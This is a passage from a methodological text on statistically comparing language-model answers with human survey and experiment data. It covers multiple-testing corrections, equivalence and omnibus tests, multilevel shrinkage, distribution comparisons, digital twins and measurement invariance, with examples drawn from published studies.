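Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it in 2001 to some kinds of dependence, as Gelman and colleagues mention, including one-sided tests with positive correlations like the ones here. Simulations suggest that the procedure usually works for two-sided tests too. A version that is valid under any dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 200 tests, this sum is about 5.9. But the false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical studies. With a shared human sample, most studies of truly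 matching models would have no false rejections, and a few would have many.

*Dunnett's test*, from 1955, compares several treatments with one control group and uses the correlation between those comparisons. With the correlation of 0.8, this type of test would require a gap of about 5.7 points for ten models, compared with 6.3 for Bonferroni. Holm compares his own procedure with a refined version of Dunnett's for nine treatments and one control. The strictest critical value is 2.54 for Dunnett and 2.71 for Holm, so Holm's simpler method loses fairly little power.

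The classical version of Dunnett's test also assumes that all groups have the same spread and that the treatments have equal numbers of observations. People and models violate the first assumption badly. Researchers who have the individual answers can avoid it by resampling. They first shift every group's answers so that the averages are equal. They then draw whole people with all their answers, draw runs for each model, and record the largest t-value among the 200 pairs. After repeating the draws thousands of times, they set the threshold at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This method preserves the real correlations and the unequal spreads.

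### Counting rejections

Researchers who run hundreds of tests often summarise the results by the share that reject the null hypothesis. Hong and colleagues use these rejection rates as misalignment scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo. As described earlier, the rate was at least 75% of 498 survey questions for every demographic group.

If the model had matched a group perfectly, about 25 of the 498 tests would have rejected at the 0.05 level by chance. At least 370 rejected for each group, which is too many for chance to explain. We can therefore conclude that the model differs from every group on many questions without correcting for multiple tests, although any single rejection could be false.

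The score itself is hard to interpret, because it depends on the number of people as well as on the model. Suppose a model gives exactly 5 points more than people in each of 498 scenarios like the dictator game, always with 100 runs. The expected score would be:

| People per scenario | Expected share of rejections |
|---|---|
| 36 | 22% |
| 144 | 60% |
| 576 | 94% |

The same model with the same gaps could look mostly aligned or almost completely misaligned, depending on the sample size. A survey usually has fewer respondents from a small group than from a large one, so the small group's score will tend to be lower even if the model represents both equally badly. Scores can be compared between groups only if their samples are similar in size, and between models only if they had similar numbers of runs.

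A count of rejections also doesn't show how large the differences are. In the tipping task, people left 19.1% on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro left 18.9% and GPT-3.5 left 9.0%. Arunasalam and colleagues used a rank test and found that both models differed significantly from people. Each result counts as one rejection, even though Gemini's average differed from people's by 0.2 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 10.1.

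The choice of correction can change such a count a great deal. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, had three models explain why people of different nationalities, races and religions succeeded or failed. Their score is the probability a model gives to effort and ability minus the probability it gives to luck and the difficulty of the task. They tested whether the score differed from zero for many combinations of identity and situation, and reported the number of significant results before and after two corrections:

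| Model and dimension | Tests | Uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B, nationality | 600 | 478 | 472 | 372 |
| Qwen 32B, nationality | 600 | 477 | 470 | 381 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, religion | 240 | 214 | 214 | 203 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction removes almost no rejections because so many tests are significant. With 472 rejections out of 600 tests, its threshold is 0.05 × 472 / 600 = 0.039, close to the original 0.05. Holm's threshold starts at 0.00008 and rises only to about 0.0002 by the time the procedure stops, with 372 rejections. On average, roughly 24 of the 472 Benjamini-Hochberg rejections could be false, while Holm's procedure has at most a 5% chance of making even one false rejection.

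Raj and colleagues base their claims on the first correction, use the second as a check, and emphasize effect sizes more than p-values. Publishing all three counts is good practice, and comparisons with people could easily do the same. Their tests compare each model with the fixed value of zero, so they involve no human sampling error, but they also can't show whether people would explain the same successes and failures differently.

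### Tests that never reach the paper

A correction can only account for the tests the researcher counts. If someone tries five prompts on each of ten models and reports only the most dramatic result for each model, the family has 50 tests, not 10. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings, and the model's true average equals the human average under all of them. The chance that at least one wording shows a significant difference is about 22%. It would be 64% if each wording were compared with a new human sample, but using the same sample for all of them makes the test results correlated.

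A researcher who hopes for a match has an incentive instead to report the attempt that came closest to the human average. If a model's true gap from that average is 8 points, the chance of finding no significant difference is about 5% with one batch of 100 runs, but about 16% when the researcher collects ten batches and reports the closest. A Bonferroni correction for the ten attempts raises that chance to about 48%, because it lowers the significance threshold to 0.005.

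Researchers can also make hidden attempts by trying more than one test. In another pilot study, Vitali and Banaji had people and GPT-4o rate someone who had said that a man who performs surgery is more likely to be a doctor than a woman who does the same. People's ratings averaged 2.28 out of 7 and GPT-4o's averaged 1.81. The difference was significant in a t-test (p < 0.001) but not in a Mann-Whitney test (p = 0.488). Vitali and Banaji published both results and gave more weight to the Mann-Whitney test, arguing that the small spread of GPT-4o's ratings had inflated the t-value.

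That explanation is doubtful, because about 95% of the squared standard error comes from the human sample. A more likely explanation is that the human ratings were skewed. More than a quarter of the people gave the lowest possible rating on all four questions, while others were much more lenient, which raises the human average without changing the ranks much. The t-test, which does compare averages, shows that GPT-4o was harsher. A researcher who reported only the Mann-Whitney test could have presented these data as a match.

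Researchers can solve part of the problem by disclosing the variations they tried. Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the answer options in three multiple-choice tasks. All six models changed their choices substantially, but no order brought those choices close to people's. Because they published the failed variations along with the main result, readers can see that the mismatch doesn't depend on one particular prompt.

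When a researcher needs to try many prompts before choosing one, testing the chosen prompt on new data is a better safeguard than any correction for multiple tests. That final test needs new people as well as new model runs. A prompt chosen because it brings the model close to the average of 144 people is partly fitted to the sampling error in that average. Comparing new runs with the same 144 people reuses that error, so the match would look confirmed even if the true human average were several points away.

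## Reaching one verdict over all scenarios

Corrections for multiple tests determine which individual results a researcher can report, but most readers want to know whether the model matches people overall. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco show in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* how loosely an overall verdict can follow from the tests. They asked 26 models and about 250 people 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. After a Bonferroni correction, the distributions of answers differed significantly on 23 questions, and on 19 of the 25 either the models or the people tended to give higher answers.

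Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models do a "fairly good job" overall, and write that the models' average or median was never wildly different from the human one. Yet when asked how many days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 and models gave 90. Many of the other differences were modest, which gives the favourable verdict some support. But the paper states no rule for combining the 25 results, so another reader could draw the opposite conclusion from the same table.

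The right rule depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher tests one model in 20 scenarios like the invented dictator game, with a margin of 5 points in each:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model matches people in every scenario | TOST in each at an alpha of 0.05, and all 20 must pass |
| The model matches people in the scenarios on this list | TOST in each at a corrected alpha |
| The model matches people in at least 15 scenarios | Partial conjunction test |
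| The model is not biased up or down on average | TOST on the average gap |
| The model differs from people somewhere | Omnibus test |

### A match in every scenario

The null hypothesis for the first claim is that the true gap is at least 5 points, in either direction, in one or more of the 20 scenarios. The researcher runs TOST in each scenario at the full alpha of 0.05 and makes the claim only if all 20 tests pass. This is called an *intersection-union test* because the claim is the intersection of 20 matches, all of which must hold, and the null hypothesis is the union of the 20 ways a match could fail.

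Berger's 1980 technical report *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (journal version 1982) explains the principle with upholstery fabric. A buyer wants fabric that is strong enough, keeps its colour and resists fire. The buyer tests each property at an alpha of 0.05 and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. If the fabric is too weak, the buyer can accept it only when the strength test wrongly passes it. That happens at most 5% of the time, and requiring the fabric to pass the other tests cannot raise that chance, so the buyer needs no correction for running several tests. The argument also works when the tests are correlated, so it covers a study in which the same people answer all 20 scenarios.

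The drawback of requiring a pass in every scenario is low power. If a model whose true averages equal the human ones has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent scenarios, it passes all of them only 0.9^20 ≈ 12% of the time. In the original study, a perfect match passes a single scenario 45% of the time, so its chance of passing all 20 would be about one in ten million.

For a perfect model to pass all 20 tests 80% of the time, each test needs a power of almost 99%. That takes about 500 people and 350 runs per scenario, compared with 144 and 100 in the original study. If the model's true gap were 2 points in every scenario, still well inside the margin, the same 80% pass rate would take about 1,240 people and 860 runs per scenario.

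Using the same people in every scenario helps somewhat, because the sampling errors in the scenario averages then tend to be large or small together. If people's answers in any two scenarios correlate at 0.5, the 12% rises to about 26%.

Drug regulators face this problem when they require a generic drug to match the original in both the total amount absorbed and the peak concentration in the blood. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) notes that power falls rapidly as the number of outcomes grows, especially if some of them vary a lot, and proposes adjusting alpha to recover some of the lost power.

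Such an adjustment is possible because the test wrongly claims a match less often than its alpha allows. Berger proves that the false acceptance rate can reach the full 5% when each standard is a single lower limit, since one property can just miss its limit while all the others are far above theirs. But the best possible gap is zero, so scenarios with no true gap can still fail by chance. If one true gap is exactly at the 5-point limit and the other 19 scenarios each pass independently 90% of the time, the researcher wrongly claims a match in only 0.05 × 0.9^19 ≈ 0.7% of studies.

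Every added scenario makes it harder to establish that the model matches humans in all of them, so a researcher who wants a match has a reason to drop the difficult ones. The registered plan should therefore list the scenarios.

### Naming the scenarios that match

Researchers often run TOST in all 20 scenarios and report a match in whichever ones pass. This approach needs a correction for multiple testing, because if every true gap were exactly 5 points, an alpha of 0.05 would produce one false match on average.

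*A Novel and Simple Rule of Thumb for Multiplicity Control* (Lauzon and Caffo, 2008) points out that the Bonferroni correction works the same way for equivalence tests as for tests of difference. With 20 tests, alpha is 0.0025 in both cases, but adding tests makes a match harder to claim with equivalence tests and easier with tests of difference.

The table shows the drawback in the larger version of the dictator game, with 1,440 people, 1,000 runs and a standard error of 0.71 points. The last two columns give the chance that a scenario passes.

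| Tests | Alpha for each | Largest gap that passes | True gap of 2 passes | True gap of 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.8 points | over 99% | 88% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 3.0 points | 92% | 51% |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 2.5 points | 78% | 26% |

An observed gap of 3 points passes easily as a single test, only just passes among 20 tests (p = 0.0023), and fails among 200. A perfect match would still pass almost every time. In the original study, nothing could pass among 20 tests, because even a gap of zero fails at the less strict alpha of 0.01.

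A researcher who also wants to know whether ten models match one another has 45 pairs to compare. Lauzon and Caffo propose dividing alpha by only k − 1 when comparing every pair among k groups, which is 9 here. They reason that if no two groups match, their averages must all be at least one margin apart, so only neighbouring groups are close enough to pass by mistake. In their example, seven preparations of capsules containing living cells gave 21 comparisons, and the milder rule reversed the verdict in four.

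That reasoning fails when some groups do match. Suppose five models give 30 points and the other five give 35. Each model matches four others, but 25 pairs are exactly one margin apart. At an alpha of 0.05 / 9, the error rates for those pairs add up to about 14%, so the rule no longer guarantees a family-wise error rate of at most 5%. A correction that Caffo, Lauzon and Röhmel published in 2013 divides alpha by k²/4, which is 25 for ten groups. *A More Powerful Familywise Error Controlling Procedure* (2020) adds two stepwise versions of this correction, which gained power in simulations while keeping the family-wise error rate at or below alpha.

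None of this helps when a researcher compares each model only with people, because, as Lauzon and Caffo note, their rule then gives the same alpha as Bonferroni.

### A match in at least 15 scenarios

Requiring a match in every scenario is too strict for many purposes. A researcher might accept a model that matches people in at least 15 of the 20 scenarios, and could fix that number in advance. The null hypothesis is then that the model matches in 14 or fewer.

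A *partial conjunction test* examines this directly. With n scenarios and a required number k, the researcher sorts the TOST p-values from smallest to largest, takes the k-th one and checks whether

(n − k + 1) × k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05

We can conclude that the model matches humans in at least 15 of 20 scenarios if the fifteenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. Suppose the model matches in only 14. The fifteenth-smallest p-value can then be that small only if at least one of the six mismatched scenarios has a p-value of at most 0.0083, and the chance of that is at most 6 × 0.0083 = 5%.

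The two claims discussed so far correspond to the extremes of this test. When k is 20, the formula requires only that the largest p-value be below 0.05, which is the intersection-union test. When k is 1, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 20, which is Bonferroni's threshold.

The test is most useful when the model has a few clear failures. Suppose the standard error is 0.71 and the true gap is zero in 18 of 20 scenarios but 8 points in the other two. The model will almost never pass in all 20, but a test of whether it matches humans in at least 18 will succeed nearly every time.

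The claim doesn't identify which scenarios match. If 15 observed gaps were all 3.2 points and the other five were much larger, each of the 15 would have a p-value of about 0.0055. The researcher could claim at least 15 matches but could not name any of them, because no p-value is below 0.0025, which is both the Bonferroni threshold and Holm's first threshold.

### Average gaps and correlations

Many researchers skip the separate tests and combine the scenarios into one number. A common method is the *paired t-test*. The researcher calculates the gap in each scenario and tests whether the average of the 20 gaps differs from zero:

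t = average gap / (SD of the gaps / √20)

Pairing makes sense because both people and models are more generous in some scenarios than in others, and subtraction removes that shared variation. But the test only checks for average bias. If the model gives 10 points more than people do in ten scenarios and 10 points less in the other ten, the average gap is zero, so t is zero and the p-value is 1.

An equivalence test applied to the average gap doesn't solve this. In the same example, the 90% interval for the average gap is about ±4 points, so TOST shows equivalence within 5 points even though the model is off by 10 points in every scenario.

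Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, used a paired test on real data. They asked 50 IT and security professionals and five models to rate, from 0 to 10, the risk that a fictional business partner posed to a company. The 18 questions each covered one control in a widely used security framework, and each model answered five times. People's ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94.

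| Model | Average gap | Correlation with people | Paired t, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | −0.68 | 0.82 | 4.91 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −2.10 | 0.71 | 12.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −1.73 | 0.80 | 17.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −1.87 | 0.63 | 11.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.91 | 0.86 | 9.59 |
| Average of the five | −1.66 | 0.81 | 12.94 |

The models' average ratings rose and fell with people's but were much lower. Both can be true because correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings. A model that rated every scenario exactly 20 points lower than people did would have a correlation of 1. Gemini had the highest correlation with people, although its ratings were nearly 2 points too low, almost three times ChatGPT's gap. Conversely, if the human averages in 20 scenarios all lay between 29 and 31 points, a model could be within a point of each one and still have a correlation near zero.

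The t-value doesn't rank the models by closeness either. Llama has the second-smallest gap but the largest t, because its ratings were too low by a similar amount on nearly every question.

Pinto and colleagues also compared the models with just the 18 less senior participants. They state that all the resulting p-values were below 0.001, but their table gives p = 0.319 (t = 1.02) for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's average gap was only −0.20, partly because gaps on individual questions, which ranged from −2.2 to +1.2, cancelled out. For example, ChatGPT rated the risk from an incomplete hardware inventory far lower than these participants did, and the risk from the partner's handling of software vulnerabilities higher.

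### An omnibus test

An *omnibus test* squares the gaps before adding them, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is zero in every scenario. If a new group of people answers each scenario, the errors are independent and the statistic is:

χ² = sum of (gap / SE)²

If all the true gaps are zero, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per scenario. With 20 scenarios, it exceeds 31.4 only 5% of the time.

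When the standard errors are equal, the statistic splits into two parts, one from the average gap and one from the spread of the gaps around that average. The table uses the original standard error of √5 ≈ 2.24 points.

| Observed gaps in 20 scenarios | From the average | From the spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All +3 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Ten at +10 and ten at −10 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Average 3, SD 4 | 36 | 61 | 97 |
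| *Cutoff at an alpha of 0.05* | *3.8* | *30.1* | *31.4* |

In the first row, no single gap is significant (each has a p-value of 0.18), but the gaps are jointly significant. Testing the average works better when the model errs in the same direction in every scenario, since 36 is far above that test's cutoff of 3.8 but only slightly above the joint test's cutoff of 31.4. In the second row, the problem shows up only in the spread of the gaps.

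If the same people answer every scenario, the simple sum can be badly wrong, because one unusually stingy group makes all 20 gaps positive. With the correlation of 0.5 between people's answers to different scenarios, the correct statistic for the first row is 4.2 instead of 36, which is far from significant. In the second row it rises from 400 to 667, because a shared error would move all the gaps in the same direction, and here half are positive and half negative. Calculating the correct statistic requires the covariances between the gaps, and therefore the individual human answers.

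Published averages are sometimes enough to reach a verdict. In the risk study, the simple sum over the 18 questions comparing ChatGPT with all 50 professionals is about 115, against a cutoff of 28.9. If every pair of questions has the same positive correlation between ratings, the corrected statistic is at least about 73, however strong that correlation is. ChatGPT's ratings therefore differ from the professionals' on at least some questions, unless its averages, which come from only five runs each, are very noisy.

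For the 18 less senior participants, the simple sum is 32 and the nominal p-value is about 0.02. But the chi-square distribution assumes the standard errors are known, and here each is estimated from only 18 people. Allowing for that raises the p-value above 0.05. Eighteen people are also too few to give usable estimates of all the correlations between 18 questions, so these data can't establish whether ChatGPT matches the less senior group.

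Like any test of difference, the omnibus test doesn't use the margin. If the true gap were 2 points in each of 20 independent scenarios, the test would reject about 65% of the time, even though every gap would be within the 5-point margin.

### How much the true gaps vary

A multilevel model estimates the size of the bias and how much it varies across scenarios. It treats each scenario's observed gap as the sum of an average true gap, a deviation specific to that scenario, and sampling error.

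In the third row of the table above, the observed gaps have an average of 3 points and an SD of 4, so their variance is 16. Sampling error accounts for 5 of that (the squared standard error), so the true gaps have a variance of about 11 and an SD of about 3.3 points.

If the true gaps roughly follow a bell curve, about 28% of them are more than 5 points from zero. The model would still pass an equivalence test on the average gap with a margin of 5 points, because the 90% interval for that average runs from about 1.5 to 4.5 points.

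The model also improves the estimate for each scenario by *shrinkage*, which moves a noisy gap towards the average. The observed gap keeps only the share of its deviation that reflects real variation, here 11 / 16 ≈ 69%:

estimated true gap = 3 + 0.69 × (observed gap − 3)

An observed gap of 12 points becomes about 9.2, and one of −1 becomes about 0.2. The correction makes sense because the most extreme gaps are usually extreme partly by chance. With more people and runs, the sampling variance falls and the estimates shrink less.

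Shrinkage can mislead a researcher who is looking for matches. If the average gap is near zero and the data are very noisy, shrinkage pulls every estimate towards zero, and all 20 scenarios look like close matches. The researcher should therefore report intervals for each scenario's gap and for the SD of the true gaps. In the example, the data from 20 scenarios are compatible with an SD anywhere from about 2.1 to 5.4 points. If the average gap is 3, the share of scenarios within the margin could then be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

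### When the scenarios are a sample

The average gap is 3 points, and its standard error depends on which scenarios the claim covers, just as it does with different wordings of a prompt. For a claim about only these 20 scenarios, each answered by a new group of people, the standard error is 2.24 / √20 = 0.5, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 4 points. For a claim about all scenarios of this type, the standard error is 4 / √20 ≈ 0.89, and the interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points.

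The uncertainty is much greater for a single new scenario, where the 95% prediction interval for the true gap is about −4 to 10 points. This is the relevant interval for someone who has validated a model on 20 scenarios and wants to use it in a twenty-first without human data.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made the classic case for treating materials as a sample in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Researchers who studied how people process words would test a few dozen words on a group of participants and calculate significance as if those were the only words in the language. Their results could be expected to hold for new participants, but not necessarily for new words. Clark's remedy was to run one analysis across participants and another across words, and to combine the two statistics. For a comparison of two averages, each F below is a squared t:

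min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

The combined value is always smaller than either of the two, so a result has to be solid across both participants and words.

A paired t-test over scenarios treats the scenarios as a sample but ignores the error that all the gaps share because the same people answered every question. This is the opposite of the mistake Clark criticised. In the risk study, ratings on one question had an SD of about 2.44 across the 50 professionals. If a cautious person is equally cautious on every question, the human average over all 18 questions has a standard error of up to 2.44 / √50 ≈ 0.35 points. For the five models combined, Clark's formula then reduces t from 12.94 to about 4.5, which still supports the conclusion that they rate risks lower than people do. For ChatGPT alone, t could fall from 4.91 to about 1.8, which is not significant. Calculating the actual reductions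 would require the individual ratings.

Treating the questions as a sample also requires deciding what population they represent. These 18 cover every control in the framework, but all describe one fictional company whose answers are mostly reassuring. They can therefore support a conclusion about how models rate companies that present themselves well, but not about whether models would also underrate the risk of a company with obvious failings.

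#### Ninety-four dictator games

In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) used a much broader collection, with instructions for 108 dictator game experiments from 38 articles and 12 countries. They asked GPT-4, then a leading chatbot, how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. This tests the model's predictions about people rather than its own choices, but the statistics are the same.

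In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% of the money on average and GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. Its prediction was too high in 74 of the games. The human average is close to the 28.3% found in a review of 616 dictator game experiments, which suggests that the collection is fairly typical.

Capraro and colleagues tested the difference with a rank test for two unrelated groups (z = 6.739, p < 0.001), even though each prediction is paired with one experiment. A paired test is more appropriate, and the published counts allow a simple one. If GPT-4 were equally likely to guess too high or too low, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 74 to 20 would be far below 0.001. Experiments from one article may share participants and wording, so 94 overstates the number of independent observations. But even 38 observations split in the same proportion would give a p-value of about 0.0005.

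The average gap of 12 percentage points applies only to the standard game. In eight games where players could also take money from the other person, people on average took the equivalent of 16.7%, but GPT-4 predicted they would give 17.6%, a gap of about 34 points. In six all-or-nothing games that differed only in the verb describing the choice, the gap was about 32 points for "boost" and 26 for "steal". An average over all 108 experiments would depend on how many of each type the researchers found, so separate estimates are more useful.

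#### Prompts within languages

Scenarios can also come in groups, such as several prompts in each of several languages. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, studied whether models' answers are more alike than people's, using 23 models and 30 prompts in each of 13 languages. They measured the similarity between answers to one prompt (1 means identical in direction) rather than an average choice, but their analysis is a good example of how to combine results from many prompts.

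The researchers had 50 answers from every model and about three from people for each prompt. They reduced these to one similarity score for models and one for people, then subtracted the human score from the model score, so each prompt counted once however many answers it had. They tested the average difference with a *sign-flip test*. If model answers were as similar to each other as human answers were, a difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random 20,000 times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

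Over all 390 prompts, repeated answers from one model had a similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. When Davey and colleagues resampled individual prompts, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.200 ran from 0.186 to 0.214. When they resampled whole languages and then prompts within them, the interval was about twice as wide, from 0.169 to 0.228. The wider interval suits a claim about languages in general, although ten of the 13 languages are European and none is Arabic or Korean.

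They also tested each of the 299 combinations of model and language separately. After Holm's correction, models were significantly more uniform than people in 271 of them, and 280 were significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Three combinations, all in Basque, were significant in the opposite direction.

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, and by 0.093 on average. Basque was again the exception, with human answers more alike, and that reversal was also significant.

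## What equal averages leave out

A model whose answers vary much less than people's can still have the same average. Suppose 72 of the 144 people in the dictator game give nothing and the other 72 give 60 points, while the model gives 30 in every run. Both averages are 30, although every person's choice is 30 points away from the model's. The human SD is about 30 and the standard error 2.5, so the 90% interval for the gap between the averages runs from −4.2 to 4.2 points, and TOST shows equivalence within 5 points.

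For some questions this does no harm. The model correctly predicts that 1,000 such people would give about 30,000 points in total. But it also predicts that every recipient gets at least 20 points, when only half do.

### Tests of spread and of whole distributions

The Mann-Whitney test doesn't detect the problem either, because exactly half the people give less than the model. A test that compares variances does detect it. The simplest is the F-test, which divides one variance by the other. In the original version of the game the ratio is 24² / 10² = 5.76, and with these sample sizes a ratio above about 1.45 is significant. But the F-test is unreliable when answers don't follow a bell curve, and gifts rarely do. The *Brown-Forsythe test* is more reliable for such data. It replaces each answer with its distance from the group's median and compares the average distances, which in the new example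 are 30 points for people and 0 for the model.

A model's choices can differ from people's even when the averages and spreads are equal. If the model gave 15 points in 80% of runs and 90 in the rest, its average and SD would both be 30, the same as people's, but none of its choices would match any person's. Detecting this requires a test that compares whole distributions, such as the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*. For every amount, the researcher compares the share of people who gave that much or less with the share of runs that did, and takes the largest difference. Here it is 50 percentage points, because half the people gave less than 15 and no run did. With 144 people and 100 runs, a difference above about 18 points is significant. That cutoff is too high when many answers fall on the same round numbers, so a permutation test gives a more accurate p-value.

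These all test for a difference, so a non-significant result doesn't establish that the distributions match. Showing that they match requires a measure of how far apart they are and a margin within which they count as matching. One possible measure is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average change in answers, in points, that would turn one distribution into the other. The model that always gives 30 is 30 points from the human distribution, and the one that gives 15 or 90 is 27 points from it. Two groups of 144 people from the same population would typically be about 3 points apart.

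Repeated runs of a model may be more like one person's answers than a crowd's, so a narrow spread in the model's answers isn't always a failure. If a researcher wants the runs to represent a crowd, they have to give the model a source of variety, such as a description of a different person for each run.

### Digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the most detailed version of this idea. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then had this "twin" answer new questions that the person also answered. They ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

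Each twin has a human counterpart, so individual answers can be compared as well as averages. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. A second measure is the correlation between the two sets of answers across people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
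| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers score. The 500 answers added almost nothing to the model's performance with demographic facts alone, although they did help it judge who would score higher than whom.

The averages didn't match well either. They differed by a mean of 0.35 human standard deviations, and the difference was significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes after a Bonferroni correction. By the paper's rough estimate, an average over all the twins is about as accurate as an average of ten people. The spread was wrong even more consistently, with twins varying less than people on 154 outcomes and significantly less on 140. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did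 no better overall.

A model's match to the human average, its accuracy for each person and its correlation with people's answers can each improve without the others, as an example from Peng and colleagues shows. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics answer 3 and 3, and twins given more information answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers are off by one point per person. The better-informed twins rank the two people correctly, but their average is 4, while the other twins match the human average of 3.

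Matching the whole distribution doesn't guarantee good individual predictions either. In the dictator game above, a model that gave 0 or 60 at random would reproduce the human distribution. If each of its choices were compared with one person's choice, it would be right half the time and 60 points off the other half, an average error of 30 points. The model that always gives 30 has the same average error.

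Other researchers have begun to test such patterns directly. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, compared 15 models with seven social surveys on five types of statistical pattern. They found clear limitations when the models had little information about each respondent, and preliminary evidence that training on data from the field helps.

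### Looking typical

Mei and colleagues devised a "Turing test" that measures whether a model's choice is more common among people than a randomly drawn person's choice. They applied it to two early versions of ChatGPT. The GPT-4 version won 45% of comparisons and lost 31%, with the rest tied. When they drew both choices from people, each side won about 40%. By this standard, the GPT-4 version's choices looked more typical of people than a random person's, even though they were often more generous than the human average.

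A model can pass even when its average is far from the human average. In the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect, 45% of people cooperated. A model that always defected would have a cooperation rate of 0%, but it would never lose a comparison, because defecting is the more common human choice. A model that cooperated exactly 45% of the time would only draw.

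Conversely, a model can match the human average but lose every comparison, as it does when people give either 0 or 60 and it always gives 30. ChatGPT-4 had a milder form of this problem as the investor in a trust game, where it usually invested half its money while people tended towards the extremes.

In the five economic decisions that Wang and colleagues studied, comparing averages and applying a Turing test ranked the models differently. Llama had the fewest significant differences from human averages, but it failed the Turing test in two games, the most of any model.

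A model that passes for human more often than people do is, strictly speaking, distinguishable from them. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* raises this point about conversation, where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human significantly more often than they did real people. Mei and colleagues note that a judge who knew the model's habits could exploit them. For example, a judge who knew that the model always made the most common human choice would identify it as the machine every time.

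### The same score, a different trait

Researchers often go beyond comparing choices and conclude that the model is as generous, or as open to experience, as people are. That conclusion requires *measurement invariance*, which means that the questions measure the trait in the same way for both.

Suppose a questionnaire item about generosity has a scale from 1 to 7, and that people's answers depend on their true generosity, from 0 to 10, like this:

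answer = 2 + 0.4 × generosity

Suppose a person's answer equals 2 plus 0.4 times their generosity, so a person with a generosity of 5 answers 4. Suppose also that the model tends to agree with any statement a little more than people do, so its formula starts at 3 instead of 2. The model then also answers 4 with a generosity of only 2.5, and it would be wrong to conclude from the equal answers that the two are equally generous.

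Psychologists distinguish several levels of invariance. *Configural* invariance means that the same items belong together in both groups. *Metric* invariance adds that each item is tied to its trait with the same strength in both groups (the 0.4 above). *Scalar* invariance adds that each item has the same starting point in both groups. Equal average scores imply equal average traits only if scalar invariance holds.

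Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested the first two levels with digital twins and two personality questionnaires. They treated each questionnaire as a network in which related items form clusters. On the first questionnaire, which has 44 items, one of four models reproduced the expected five clusters however much information it was given about each person, while the other three did so only with some kinds of information. None of the models reached full metric invariance with people, and more than half of the items had ties to their clusters that differed significantly from those in the human data. Similar scores for openness, for example, could come from different relations among the openness items.

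The results on the second questionnaire were less one-sided. Fewer than half of the items differed, and the human answers themselves didn't form five clean clusters, so the mismatch isn't entirely due to the models.

Zhang and Ma did not test scalar invariance, which comparing averages requires. They argue that the twins would fail almost automatically because of their narrow spread. They found that correcting each item for its typical error largely removed the differences in average trait scores but hardly improved the correlations between people's answers and their twins'. A researcher can therefore make the averages agree without making the questionnaire measure the same thing in twins and people.

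People in a paid experiment give up money, while the model gives up nothing. This difference affects the claim that they are equally generous, but not the claim that both give 30 points.

Average judgments can also match when the reasons behind them differ. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models' ratings of a doctor with people's ratings from a published study. The doctor either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it. On a six-point scale, reporting raised people's ratings of the doctor's character by 1.23 points and DeepSeek-V3's by a similar 1.12. But it also raised DeepSeek's ratings of the doctor's desire to help others by 1.74 points, while people's ratings of that motive didn't change. People's ratings of the doctor's hostility rose by 0.66 points, and DeepSeek's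 fell slightly.

### A small change of wording

If a model gives the same answers as people but for different reasons, a small change to a scenario may make their answers differ. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using 30 moral scenarios for which an earlier study had found almost perfect correlations between model and human ratings. They changed the scenarios' meaning by altering a few words, sometimes only a single letter. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

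| Original → new version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
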